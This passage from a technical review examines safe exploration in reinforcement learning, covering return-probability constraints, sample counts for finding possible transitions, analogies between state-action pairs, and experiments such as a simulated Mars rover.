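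This definition applies to whole policies because single actions can't be labeled safe or unsafe once some risk is allowed. For example, the rush action takes the tightrope walker across the rope with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes her lose her balance. After one rush she can still get home with probability 0.9, and after two with probability 0.81. If the required probability is 0.8, a policy that rushes twice is safe, but one that rushes three times is not. Roderick and colleagues can work with sets of state-action pairs because they allow no such risk, so they exclude rush.

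Moldovan and Abbeel also require one return policy for all the dynamics in the belief. A way back in each possible world isn't enough, because the agent doesn't know which world it is in. If the path back runs to the left in half of the worlds and to the right in the other half, the agent has to guess which way to go.

### From an intractable constraint to a usable one

The agent aims to collect reward and information without breaking the safety constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore add an *exploration bonus* $\xi$ to the reward of actions the agent knows little about, and choose the safe outbound policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t(r+\xi)$.

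Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, as a journey home. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. A step of the journey succeeds only if the corresponding variable is true, and under the agent's belief all assignments are equally likely. The agent has a non-zero chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

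Planning with transition probabilities averaged over the belief, as though the averages were the true values, can badly overestimate the chance of returning. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either always open or permanently jammed, with equal probability. The averaged model gives each push a 50% chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps pushing appears certain to get through eventually. But no number of pushes will open a jammed door, so the robot has a 50% chance of being trapped.

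Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averages but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If $p_{s,a,s'}$ is the average probability of a transition, the correction for the pair $(s,a)$ is

$$\sigma_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-p_{s,a,s'})\big].$$

The correction is zero when the agent is sure of the probabilities and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected calculation never overstates the chance of getting home. For a door that is open with probability $q$, the correction is $-2q(1-q)$ per push, and the estimated chance of return is $2q-1$, compared with a true chance of $q$. With $q=0.8$, the estimate is 0.6, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.4, twice the true value. They report the same overestimate for a similar case in their experiments.

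The calculation then has two parts. The agent first finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance $v_s$ of getting home from each state $s$. It then finds the best exploration policy that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[(1-\gamma)\,v_{S_t}+\gamma\,\sigma_{S_t,A_t}\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

under the average dynamics. Linear programming solves both parts efficiently. The agent takes one step, updates its belief with what it observes, and plans again. Because the corrected constraint is stricter than the original, the agent may reject some policies that are in fact safe.

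### Experiments on grids and on Mars

The first experiments used a grid in which every square had a height from 1 to 5, drawn independently with equal probabilities. The agent could climb at most one level at a time but could drop any distance, so it could get stuck in a deep pit. On entering a square, it saw the heights of the surrounding squares. The bonus for a move was proportional to the number of unseen squares the move would reveal.

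In one of these grids, the agent at first avoided a diagonal move because it had found no way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map. In another, an attractive move east had a return path that would be blocked at one of the five possible heights of an unseen square. An agent that required certainty of return avoided the move, while one that tolerated some risk made it.

Moldovan and Abbeel also generated grids at random, running 1,000 trials on the smallest (10 by 10) and 20 on the largest (40 by 40). The safety constraint increased the share of the grid that the agent uncovered, because agents without it soon trapped themselves.

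The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using satellite height data divided into squares 20 metres wide. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, and it could measure heights at a distance with some noise. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The score was the reduction in the entropy of the height map, a measure of how much uncertainty the rover removed.

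| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| none | 3,214 | 1.62 |

Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average dynamics, without the correction, did as badly as the unconstrained one. No policy could meet a requirement of 1.0, presumably because the height data were noisy and the rover could never be certain of any slope.

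These figures are good evidence that an explorer gains more information by staying able to return. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they come from one stretch of terrain and don't measure how often a rover could actually get back when its chance of return was supposed to be 98%. Planning was also slow, taking 5.86 seconds per step, or about 24 hours for 15,000 steps.

### What the rover already knew

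The agent in these experiments did not know the heights of the terrain, but it knew exactly how they determine movement. A move always succeeds if the slope is within the limits, and otherwise the rover stays where it is. Roderick and colleagues point to this knowledge of the dynamics as the main difference from their own setting, in which no known formula converts the visible features of a state into transition probabilities.

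The rover's movement in the experiments is therefore uncertain but not random. Once the rover has measured two neighbouring squares accurately, it knows what will happen whenever it moves between them. The general method allows for random outcomes, but a rover that sometimes slips on sand would also need a belief about how often it slips on each kind of ground. The designer would have to supply that belief in a form that lets the rover learn about sand before driving onto it. Moldovan and Abbeel say that safe exploration usually needs a belief that links the unknowns in this way.

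The probability of returning is also a weak guarantee because it depends on the designer's belief about the dynamics. Suppose that, under this belief, a valley has a 98% chance of having a way out. Entering the valley then meets a requirement of 0.98. But if the actual valley has no way out, the rover gets trapped every time it enters, because the 98% is an average over all the valleys that are possible under the belief. If the belief is badly wrong and half of such valleys are dead ends, the rover will get trapped about half of the time while still satisfying its constraint.

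Roderick and colleagues' bound of $\delta$ on the chance of harm, by contrast, holds for every set of dynamics that fits their assumptions, including the least typical and least favourable, because the probability comes from random sampling and not from a guess about which dynamics the agent faces. Their assumptions can also be false, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

The earlier guarantee also doesn't cover a whole run. Turchetta and colleagues describe it as a guarantee at every time step, and the printed algorithm resets the agent's home to its current state each time it plans. Each plan is therefore allowed its own risk of failure, and these risks can add up over the rover's 15,000 plans.

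### Later methods that keep or drop the return

Most later methods also require some form of return. Shinde and colleagues, whose robot knows its transition probabilities, require a guaranteed route to the initial safe set through states that pass the safety test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls a state recoverable if a backup policy can return the system to a permanently safe region within $N$ steps. It allows a small chance of failure $\epsilon_t$ at each step and requires these chances to add up to a fixed total, so risk does not accumulate as it does in Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

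*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies the return requirement to continuous systems with unknown dynamics, such as racing cars and drones. The agent knows which states are forbidden but has to learn how it moves. Every plan must end in a known safe set under all the dynamics that are consistent with the agent's data. The agent doesn't have to complete the return, though. It can replan on the way and keep exploring as long as the new plan also ends in the safe set, which saves the time it would take to actually go back.

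The benchmark that Prajapat and colleagues use has a gap similar to the one that Roderick and colleagues accept. Some safe policies may be "disconnected" from those the agent can already verify, meaning that it cannot reach them through gradual changes without trying a policy that might be unsafe. The benchmark leaves these policies out, so Prajapat and colleagues show only that their agent comes close to the best connected policy.

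Plaut and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent be able to return, and give it a mentor instead. When the agent meets a state unlike any it has seen, it can ask what the mentor would do. It can then take an irreversible step if the mentor would take it. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor approaches zero, and that it asks for help less and less often. The proof covers infinitely many states but assumes that knowledge transfers between similar ones.

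The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step therefore takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, or about four million times when $n$ is 10. The method also needs someone who already knows which irreversible steps are good, whereas an agent that always keeps a way to return can explore without that help.

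## How samples reveal every possible next state

An agent that must always be able to return safely has to know every state its next action could lead to, because a single overlooked state might have no safe route back. If it doesn't know the dynamics, it has to learn these states from samples, which are records of where an action led. But a finite set of samples can miss a rare outcome.

In the tightrope example, a rush makes the walker lose her balance one time in ten. Ten rushes in a row all go well with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. So about a third of the time, a record of ten rushes looks just like the record of a harmless action. (The walker couldn't safely collect this record on the high rope, but the statistics are easier to explain as if she had it.)

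More samples make it less likely that a possible next state is missed, but no number of samples is enough by itself, because a next state can always be so rare that it probably won't appear in them. For example, if the chance of a slip is one in ten million, a million rushes will all go well about 90% of the time. A million good rushes do show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a slip is below about three in a million. That might satisfy a standard that accepts small risks, but not one that requires the chance of unavoidable harm to be exactly zero.

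*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if the coin can land heads and 0 if it can't, and no finite run of tails can show which is true.

### The minimum transition probability

Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a number $\tau>0$ such that every transition probability is either zero or at least $\tau$. In the tightrope example, $\tau$ could be any positive number up to 0.1. A process with finitely many states and actions always has a smallest non-zero transition probability, so they are assuming only that the agent knows a positive lower bound on it.

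Once the agent knows $\tau$, it can learn from not seeing a state. If a next state is possible, each sample reaches it with probability at least $\tau$, so $n$ samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-\tau)^n$. With $\tau=0.1$, the chance that 100 samples all miss it is at most about 1 in 38,000. The samples of a state-action pair are independent even if the agent chose when to take them, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

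ASE estimates all the transition probabilities of a state-action pair and waits until the estimates are accurate enough to show which ones are zero. The agent could also use a simpler method and count samples until the probability of having missed a possible next state was small enough.

### ASE's confidence width

Let $\hat T(s,a,s')$ be the share of the $n$ samples of a pair $(s,a)$ that led to $s'$. The total error of these estimates is $\sum_{s'}|\hat T(s,a,s')-T(s,a,s')|$. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 but ten rushes all reach the far platform, the estimates are 1 and 0, so the total error is 0.2.

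The agent can't calculate this error because it doesn't know $T$, but it can calculate a bound that the error is unlikely to exceed. Roderick and colleagues take the following bound, the *confidence width*, from earlier work by Strehl and Littman:

$$\hat\epsilon_T(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2\left[\ln(2^{|S|}-2)-\ln\delta_T\right]}{n}}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the total error exceeds the width.

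The formula for the confidence width comes from considering groups of next states. If the total error is at least $\epsilon$, the states that appear too often in the sample have a combined share that is too large by at least $\epsilon/2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability of this for any particular group is at most $e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^{|S|}$ possible groups, but the empty group and the group of all states always have the correct share, which leaves $2^{|S|}-2$. Adding the bounds for these groups shows that the total error is at least $\epsilon$ with probability at most $(2^{|S|}-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta_T$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the width.

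With the six states of the tightrope example and $\delta_T=10^{-6}$, the width is about 0.60 after 100 samples and 0.05 after 14,400.

### Why a width below τ/2 is enough

Roderick and colleagues prove that if the width is below $\tau/2$ and the total error is within the width, the next states with a positive estimate are exactly the possible ones. For a pair that the agent has sampled itself, the proof has two cases:

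1. If $T(s,a,s')=0$, no sample can have led to $s'$, so $\hat T(s,a,s')=0$.
2. If $T(s,a,s')>0$, then $T(s,a,s')\ge\tau$. The error for one state can't be larger than the total error, which is below $\tau/2$. So $\hat T(s,a,s')$ is greater than $\tau/2$, and in particular it isn't zero.

For such a pair, the threshold of $\tau/2$ is stricter than necessary. If the sample misses a state with a true probability of at least $\tau$, the estimate for that state is too low by at least $\tau$. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the other estimates are too high by the same total amount, and the total error is at least $2\tau$. A width below $2\tau$ therefore rules out such a miss, and reaching it takes a sixteenth of the samples needed to reach $\tau/2$. ASE uses the stricter threshold for every pair, including pairs that the agent has never tried and whose estimates have an additional error.

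### Counting samples instead of estimating probabilities

The direct test needs far fewer samples. A pair has at most $1/\tau$ possible next states, because each has a probability of at least $\tau$. The chance that $n$ samples miss at least one of them is therefore at most $(1/\tau)(1-\tau)^n$.

The table compares the two tests for $\delta_T=10^{-6}$. The papers don't give these figures, which come from putting numbers into the formulas above.

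| $\tau$ | Width test, 6 states | Width test, 100 states | Direct test, one next state | Direct test, all next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14,400 | 66,500 | 132 | 153 |
| 0.01 | 1.44 million | 6.65 million | 1,375 | 1,833 |
| 0.001 | 144 million | 665 million | 13,809 | 20,713 |

The width test needs so many samples because it measures a probability to within a fraction of $\tau$, which takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\tau^2$. Seeing an outcome once takes a number roughly proportional to $1/\tau$. The width test also needs more samples as the number of states grows, even if most of those states could never follow the action, while the number of samples the direct test needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

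In practice, the difference is even larger because ASE recalculates the width after each new sample of a pair, up to $m$ samples, and each calculation could be wrong. Roderick and colleagues therefore set $\delta_T=\delta/(2|S||A|m)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so that the probability that any width fails is at most $\delta/2$. With the twelve pairs of the tightrope example and $\delta=0.05$, the width test then needs about 16,000 samples per pair. The direct test, which can fix its number of samples in advance and check each pair only once, needs 81 samples per pair for the same overall chance of error.

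### How statistical model checking finds sets with no exit

Researchers in *statistical model checking* already use the direct test. They simulate a system many times to estimate the probability that it has some property, such as eventually reaching a goal. If a simulated run keeps revisiting the same few states, the program has to determine whether the run is trapped in them or has just not left them yet.

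Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, solve this problem with a known minimum transition probability, which they call $p_{\min}$. They look for *end components*, which are much the same as the communicating sets described earlier. Once a set of states looks like an end component, the program finds all the pairs in it that have never led outside the set. It accepts the set only if every such pair $(s,a)$ satisfies

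$$\#(s,a)>\frac{\ln\delta_T}{\ln(1-p_{\min})},$$

where $\#(s,a)$ is the number of samples of the pair over all simulations so far. This is the direct test solved for $n$. In their example, with $p_{\min}=1/3$ and $\delta_T=0.1$, six samples of each pair are enough.

The program chooses which sets to test after looking at the data, so it has to allow for every next state it might have missed. Ashok and colleagues do this by dividing the total permitted error among all the pairs found so far, with up to $1/p_{\min}$ next states each. They also divide the error among successive rounds of analysis, giving half to the first round, a quarter to the next, and so on.

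The new method had 30 minutes on a single processor core for each of 16 test problems. On 15 of them, an earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have needed more than $10^{300}$ simulation steps before its first update. The new method narrowed the probability of reaching the goal to an interval narrower than 0.1 on six problems. It learned nothing useful on five others, and on four of those it didn't finish its first batch of simulations.

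Ashok and colleagues also ran a version that was given the number of possible next states for each pair. It can keep sampling a pair until it has seen that many next states, so it doesn't need statistics to decide whether the pair has an unseen exit. Within six minutes, it reached a width below 0.1 on 14 of the 16 problems and found the exact answer on eight of those. In a model of a wireless network with 2,954 states, both versions visited every state. The version given the number of next states found the exact answer, while the other still had an interval of width 0.87 after 30 minutes. Part of the difference arises because the extra information also allows tighter bounds on the value of the probability that remains uncertain.

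These programs can sample dangerous actions because they can restart the simulation after a disaster. A safe learner can use the same statistics, but it can't sample dangerous actions as freely.

### Tighter bounds since 2019

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compare ways of estimating transition probabilities from samples. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality, which many earlier methods use, is unnecessarily loose for outcomes that either happen or don't. One alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which keeps only the probabilities under which the observed count would not be too surprising. Suppose five throws of a die produce no ones. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.55 on the probability of a one, while the Clopper–Pearson interval gives about 0.45.

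The difference is especially useful for outcomes that have never occurred. With a permitted error of $10^{-6}$, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 725 samples to bring the upper limit for an unseen next state below 0.1, while the Clopper–Pearson interval needs 138. The direct test needs nearly the same number, 132, because the two calculations for an unseen state differ only in that the interval reserves half of the permitted error for its lower limit.

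Meggendorfer and colleagues also describe a way to find the support using lower limits on the probabilities of the next states already seen. If these limits add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, there is no room for another next state. (The paper prints the threshold as $p_{\min}$, which must be a slip. With $p_{\min}=0.1$, a single next state with a lower limit of 0.2 would pass, even though up to 0.8 of the probability could lie elsewhere.) For the walk action, which has two possible next states, this method needs about 2,800 samples with Hoeffding's inequality and an error of $10^{-6}$ for each limit, which is far fewer than the width test needs but more than counting needs.

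Across whole models, the improvements reduce the number of samples by up to a factor of about a hundred. Part of this reduction comes from not estimating certain probabilities. Within an end component, for example, the program needs only the support of each action's distribution, which is the set of possible next states.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of samples fixed in advance. If a program keeps sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, the stated confidence no longer applies. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for a broad class of standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson, there are transition probabilities for which an interval recalculated forever is certain to be wrong at some point. They report that most earlier work in the field makes the mistake of checking such intervals repeatedly. As described, the 2019 method avoids this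 by dividing the allowed error among rounds, but they found that its original code didn't divide the error properly, which casts some doubt on the published precision figures.

They solve this with *confidence sequences*, intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long sampling continues. In their experiments, a corrected version of the 2019 method needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method on each problem. Their own best method needed on average 1.3 times as many, so the ratio between the two averages is a little under 40.

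A safe learner would not get all of this improvement. The programs in these experiments already knew the support of every pair and only had to estimate the probabilities. ASE also accounts for its repeated checks by dividing the error among them. In the tightrope example, a single check at a fixed time would reduce the 16,000 samples to about 8,200, so a confidence sequence based on the same bound could save at most about half. Switching to the direct test would save much more.

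### What the extra samples are good for

From the direct test, the agent learns where an action can lead, but not how often it leads there. A walker who has tried walking 153 times can be confident that it leads only to B or C, but she still has only a rough idea of her chance of getting across, which she needs to decide whether walking is worth the effort. The confidence width bounds the error in all the estimated probabilities, and so in the estimated value of any policy.

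A width just below $\tau/2$ is not very accurate for planning, though. With $\tau=0.1$, a discount factor of 0.9 and safe rewards between 0 and 1, policy values lie between 0 and 10. A standard worst-case calculation gives an error of up to 2.25 in a policy's value for a width of 0.05. The agent would need about 7.3 million samples of every pair to reduce this error to 0.1 with six states and $\delta_T=10^{-6}$. The calculation is pessimistic, but it shows that planning can require much more data than finding the support.

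An agent could therefore use the direct test to decide which actions are safe and the confidence width to decide which safe actions are best. It could then certify a pair after a few hundred samples and keep improving its estimates while using that pair. Roderick and colleagues use one set of estimates for both purposes, which keeps the algorithm simpler but delays certification.

### Where τ could come from

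Without some other assumption, the agent can't learn $\tau$ from its samples, because it would have to rule out transitions too rare to have appeared in them, so the designer has to get $\tau$ from somewhere else. Ashok and colleagues consider this a fairly light requirement in many realistic cases. In chemical reaction networks, for example, scientists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. For a system described in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, a program can read the bound from the description without building the whole model.

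It is harder to find $\tau$ for a physical robot. The maker of the vacuum cleaner might test it on many floors and find that it never slides more than two tiles, but a three-tile slide might still be possible. Dividing the floor into smaller tiles can also make the smallest non-zero probability much lower, because it spreads the same movement over more next states. If the designer models the length of a slide with a bell curve, every tile in the robot's path has some tiny chance of being the next state. The true minimum may then be so small that the agent could never collect enough samples, and almost every action near the stairs would have some chance of a fall. The designer would have to decide which of these chances to treat as zero, and the safety guarantee would depend on that decision.

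If $\tau$ is lower than it needs to be, the agent stays safe but learns more slowly. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 means the width test needs 100 times as many samples and the direct test needs about 12 times as many.

If $\tau$ is too high, the agent may certify a dangerous action. Suppose the designer sets $\tau$ to 0.1, but an action has a 0.001 chance of a fatal slip. The direct test, with its 153 samples, would miss the slip about 86% of the time. The width test takes 14,400 samples for other reasons, so it would miss the slip with probability of only about 0.0000006. The extra samples therefore give some accidental protection against a bad choice of $\tau$, at least for pairs that the agent samples itself. But if the chance of a slip is 0.0001, even the width test would miss it about 24% of the time. The agent would then treat the action as completely safe and might use it thousands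 of times. Over 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one slip would be about 63%, whatever the value of $\delta$.

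## How samples are applied to actions not yet tried

The agent needs samples of where an action leads to certify that the action is safe, but it may not take the action before certifying it. A tightrope walker can't cross a high rope 153 times to find out whether crossing is safe. But she can practise on a rope a few feet off the ground and apply what she learns to the high one, if she knows the two ropes behave alike.

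### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose an agent knows nothing about the dynamics and has four actions in its first state. For all it knows, three of them lead to certain harm and only one is harmless. It has no samples yet, so its choice can't depend on which action is harmless. Whatever learning algorithm it uses, it must pick at least one of the four with a probability of 25% or less. If that action is the harmless one, the agent comes to harm with a probability of at least 75%.

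Researchers usually give the agent an initial safe set so that it can take its first step safely. Murali and colleagues' agent knows where all its moves lead, but it still needs such a set because it doesn't know the safety function and couldn't otherwise certify any state at the start. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), which tunes a controller for a system with unknown dynamics, begins with settings known to be safe. Other methods begin with a safe policy. Wendl and colleagues give the agent one to fall back on, and Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, give it one that earns almost no reward.

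However, an initial safe set doesn't help the agent get beyond it. An edge pair is an action outside the set that is available in a state inside it. The samples the agent collects inside the set could be the same whether an edge pair is fatal or harmless, so an agent that has to be safe in both cases can never try the pair and has to stay in the initial set.

To leave the set, the agent needs knowledge that links the actions it can sample to those it can't. The designer can supply part of the dynamics directly, as Moldovan and Abbeel did by telling their Mars rover which slopes it could climb, or specify how similar different actions are. The link is less obvious in Luo and Ma's method, where the agent learns a model of the dynamics and the safety guarantee assumes that this model is *calibrated*, meaning that its margins of error contain the truth. In simple simulated tasks with two to four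 dimensions, the agent had no safety violations, while earlier methods had hundreds before they earned decent rewards. The assumption seems to have been good enough for those tasks, but the agent had no way to check it in advance.

### Analogies between pairs

Roderick and colleagues use an initial safe set together with *analogies*, which the designer also provides. An analogy between two state-action pairs has two parts. The first is a matching $\alpha$ of their next states: for each next state $s'$ of a pair $(s,a)$, it gives the equivalent next state of the other pair $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$. The second is a number $\Delta$ between 0 and 2 that limits how far the matched probabilities differ in total:

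$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s,a,s',\tilde s,\tilde a))\big|\ \le\ \Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big).$$

They illustrate this with a practice rope and a real one. A state consists of the rope the walker is on and her position $x$ along it. The matching swaps the rope and keeps the position, so arriving at position $x'$ on the real rope corresponds to arriving at $x'$ on the practice rope. If every action changes her position in the same way on both ropes, $\Delta$ is 0.

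Without the matching, the total difference between the two ropes would be 2, the largest possible value, because walking on one never leads to a position on the other. If two pairs have nothing useful in common, the designer can match every next state to a dummy state that never occurs and set $\Delta$ to 1, because each probability is then compared with zero and the probabilities add up to 1.

Some earlier work speeds up planning by sorting states into groups that behave alike. Roderick and colleagues chose not to use this simpler approach because similarity may fade gradually with distance. For example, each metre of a rope may behave much like the next while the middle behaves quite differently from the ends, so there is no natural place to divide the rope into groups.

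### From the practice rope to the real one

ASE first calculates a confidence width for every pair from that pair's own samples. It then looks for the best source of information about each pair. The candidates are the pair itself, with its own width, and every other pair, with that pair's width plus $\Delta$. The smallest of these numbers becomes the new width:

$$\epsilon^{\Delta}(s,a)=\min\Big\{\hat\epsilon_T(s,a),\ \min_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)}\big[\hat\epsilon_T(\tilde s,\tilde a)+\Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

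If ASE selects another pair, it copies that pair's estimated probabilities and uses $\alpha$ to assign each one to the right next state. ASE adds the widths because the samples may misrepresent the practice action, and the practice action may also differ from the real one.

Suppose a tightrope walker's world has six states: the near end, the far end and the mat below a practice rope, and the near end, the far end and the street below a real one. She can get up from the mat unharmed, so every action on the practice rope is in her initial safe set. In this example, $\tau$ is 0.1, $\delta_T$ is $10^{-6}$, and the analogy between the ropes is exact. The confidence interval for an action she has never tried is infinitely wide, so any practice data narrow it.

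To certify a real action, ASE needs a width below $\tau/2=0.05$, which takes about 14,400 samples of the matching practice action. After that many tries at walking and at rushing, her estimates might be as follows:

| Next state in practice | Matching state on the real rope | Walk | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near end | Near end | 0.2 | 0 |
| Far end | Far end | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mat | Street | 0 | 0.1 |

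She can conclude, without stepping onto the real rope, that walking on it leads only to its two ends and that rushing can end in a fall to the street. About 1,440 of her practice rushes ended on the mat, and each gave her a harmless sample of a fall that would have killed her on the real rope.

Suppose instead that the ropes differ slightly, so that walking on the real rope reaches the far end with probability 0.7875 instead of 0.8. The total difference $\Delta$ is then 0.025, or $\tau/4$, which leaves 0.025 for sampling error. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples needed, to about 57,400. With $\Delta=0.04$ the walker would need about 359,000, and with $\Delta$ at 0.05 or more, no amount of practice would be enough. Roderick and colleagues use analogies with a $\Delta$ of at most $\tau/4$ to enlarge the safe set.

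These extra samples aren't needed to find out where an action can lead. If $\Delta$ is less than $\tau$, the two actions must have matching sets of possible next states, because any next state that is possible on one rope has a probability of at least $\tau$, so its match on the other rope can't be impossible. The direct test, which only counts samples, would therefore need just 153 practice walks for any analogy with $\Delta$ less than $\tau$.

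ASE also uses only one source at a time. If the walker had ten identical practice ropes and tried each one 1,440 times, the width would be about 0.16, the same as for a single rope. Combining the 14,400 samples would reduce it to 0.05. But copying an estimate doesn't use up any of the permitted chance of error. If the width for the practice rope is correct and the analogies are true, every width derived from it is also correct, so one practice rope can provide estimates for a thousand real ones.

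### When an analogy is wrong

One of Roderick and colleagues' test environments is a game in which a character jumps between platforms. Every jump on concrete is high, while a jump on ice is high or low with equal probability. The character needs a high jump to reach the next platform, and a low one can end in a fatal fall.

Suppose a designer mistakenly tells the agent that ice behaves exactly like concrete, and the edge of a platform is icy. The agent practises on concrete until the interval around its estimates is narrow enough, copies the estimates to the ice and concludes that every jump from the icy edge will be high. It certifies the leap as safe, but the leap fails half of the time. More practice on concrete would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. The permitted chance of harm, $\delta$, doesn't cover false information from the designer.

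Small mistakes in $\Delta$ are less dangerous. If a real action has a possible outcome that the practice action lacks, the true difference is at least $2\tau$, as is the total error when samples miss a possible next state. ASE certifies an action only if the stated difference is below $\tau/2$, so a designer would have to understate the difference by more than $1.5\tau$ to hide a fatal outcome. The mistake about the ice is that large, because the true difference is 1 and the designer has stated 0. A wrong matching can be just as harmful. If the real rope is a metre shorter than the practice rope and the designer forgets this, a step that is harmless in practice may take the walker over the end.

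The agent might be able to discover the mistake by jumping on ice in the middle of a platform, where a low jump does no harm. If ice and concrete were the same, their estimates should differ by no more than the sum of their widths. With widths as in the six-state example, 100 jumps on ice and 14,400 on concrete allow a difference of about 0.65, and the actual difference would be about 1. But ASE doesn't make this comparison. It uses the source with the smallest width, so it would ignore the 100 jumps on ice and keep using the data from concrete.

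Such a check can only compare actions that are already safe to try, so it can't show that ice at the edge behaves like ice in the middle. Roderick and colleagues set every $\Delta$ to 0 or 1 in their experiments, so the results don't show how well ASE works with imperfect analogies either.

### Using smoothness to limit the possible outcomes

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, study a simpler case, in which the transitions are unknown but not random. Each pair has a single next state $f(s,a)$, so one sample reveals everything about it. To apply the sample to other pairs, they assume that similar actions in similar states lead to similar places. If the agent knows that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s''$, then

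$$d\big(f(s,a),s''\big)\ \le\ L_s\,d(s,s')+L_a\,d(a,a'),$$

where $d$ measures distance and the designer supplies the constants $L_s$ and $L_a$. Each known transition thus confines the result of an untried action to a circle around $s''$. The result must lie where all these circles overlap, and the action is safe if that whole area is safe.

A state counts as safe if the agent can get back from it to the initial safe set. The algorithm adds a state to the safe set if some action there can lead only to states already in the set, and repeats this until no more states qualify.

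In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is clean between positions −3 and 3 and gets muddier further out. At 9 and beyond, the robot is stuck. $L_s$ is 3 and $L_a$ is 1. Suppose a jump of −3 from position 3 is known to land at 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within 3 of 0, which is on clean ground. So the robot can get back from 4, and from everywhere between 3 and 4. A mirror-image jump makes −4 safe as well. With a larger safe set to land in, the next round extends the boundary to about 4.33, and further rounds bring it close to 4.5. After that, the robot needs new samples. It can get them safely because, if a jump of 0 is known to leave it at 3, a jump of 1 from there must land between 2 and 4.

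In this simulation, a robot that jumped at random reached an unsafe state within a few actions. The full method, which chose the jumps expected to reduce uncertainty the most, stayed safe and enlarged its safe set faster than a version that picked safe jumps at random. The second simulation put the robot on hilly ground. Random jumping caused no accidents there because the jumps were short, so this simulation is weak evidence about safety. It does show that greedy exploration can leave much of the safe range unexplored. A version that always tried to enlarge the safe set right away reached about 6.2 on one side, stayed there and never got beyond 1.7 on the other. No version reached the full safe range of −6.6 to 6.6 within 600 actions.

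The guarantee is stronger than Roderick and colleagues' because it leaves no chance of error if the constants are right. But it doesn't carry over to random transitions, where a safe outcome from an action doesn't rule out an unsafe one next time. Bıyık and colleagues expect that extending the method to random transitions would mean giving up this certainty. Both of their simulations were one-dimensional, and they note that the boundary the agent must explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

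### When the designer knows the dynamics that matter for safety

A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need to know where the dust is to avoid the stairs. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) therefore gives the agent an *abstraction*, a smaller model that leaves out everything irrelevant to safety. Harm is represented as a cost, separate from the reward. The abstraction may merge two states only if each action has the same cost in both and the same probabilities of leading to each merged state. One way to build it is to keep the variables that affect the cost, the variables that affect those, and so on, and drop the rest. The agent knows this model completely and has to learn everything else.

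In their example, the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$ under one of two conditions. Action $a$ always has a cost of 1, and $b$ always has a cost of 0. Under the first condition only $a$ earns a reward of 1, and under the second only $b$ does. The abstraction ignores the condition because the condition doesn't affect the cost.

Suppose the expected cost may not exceed 0.1 and the conditions are equally likely. The best policy takes $a$ 20% of the time under the first condition and never under the second, which earns 0.6 on average. A policy based on the abstraction alone can't distinguish the conditions and earns only 0.5. But the better policy is safe only if the agent is right about the odds. If the first condition always holds, its expected cost is 0.2, twice the limit. Simão and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. The abstract policy is safe but may not be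 the best, while a policy for the full model can be the best but isn't guaranteed to be safe. Their algorithm starts cautiously and moves towards the better policy as it learns. They prove that it never exceeds the limit during training, and report that it eventually performed optimally in their experiments.

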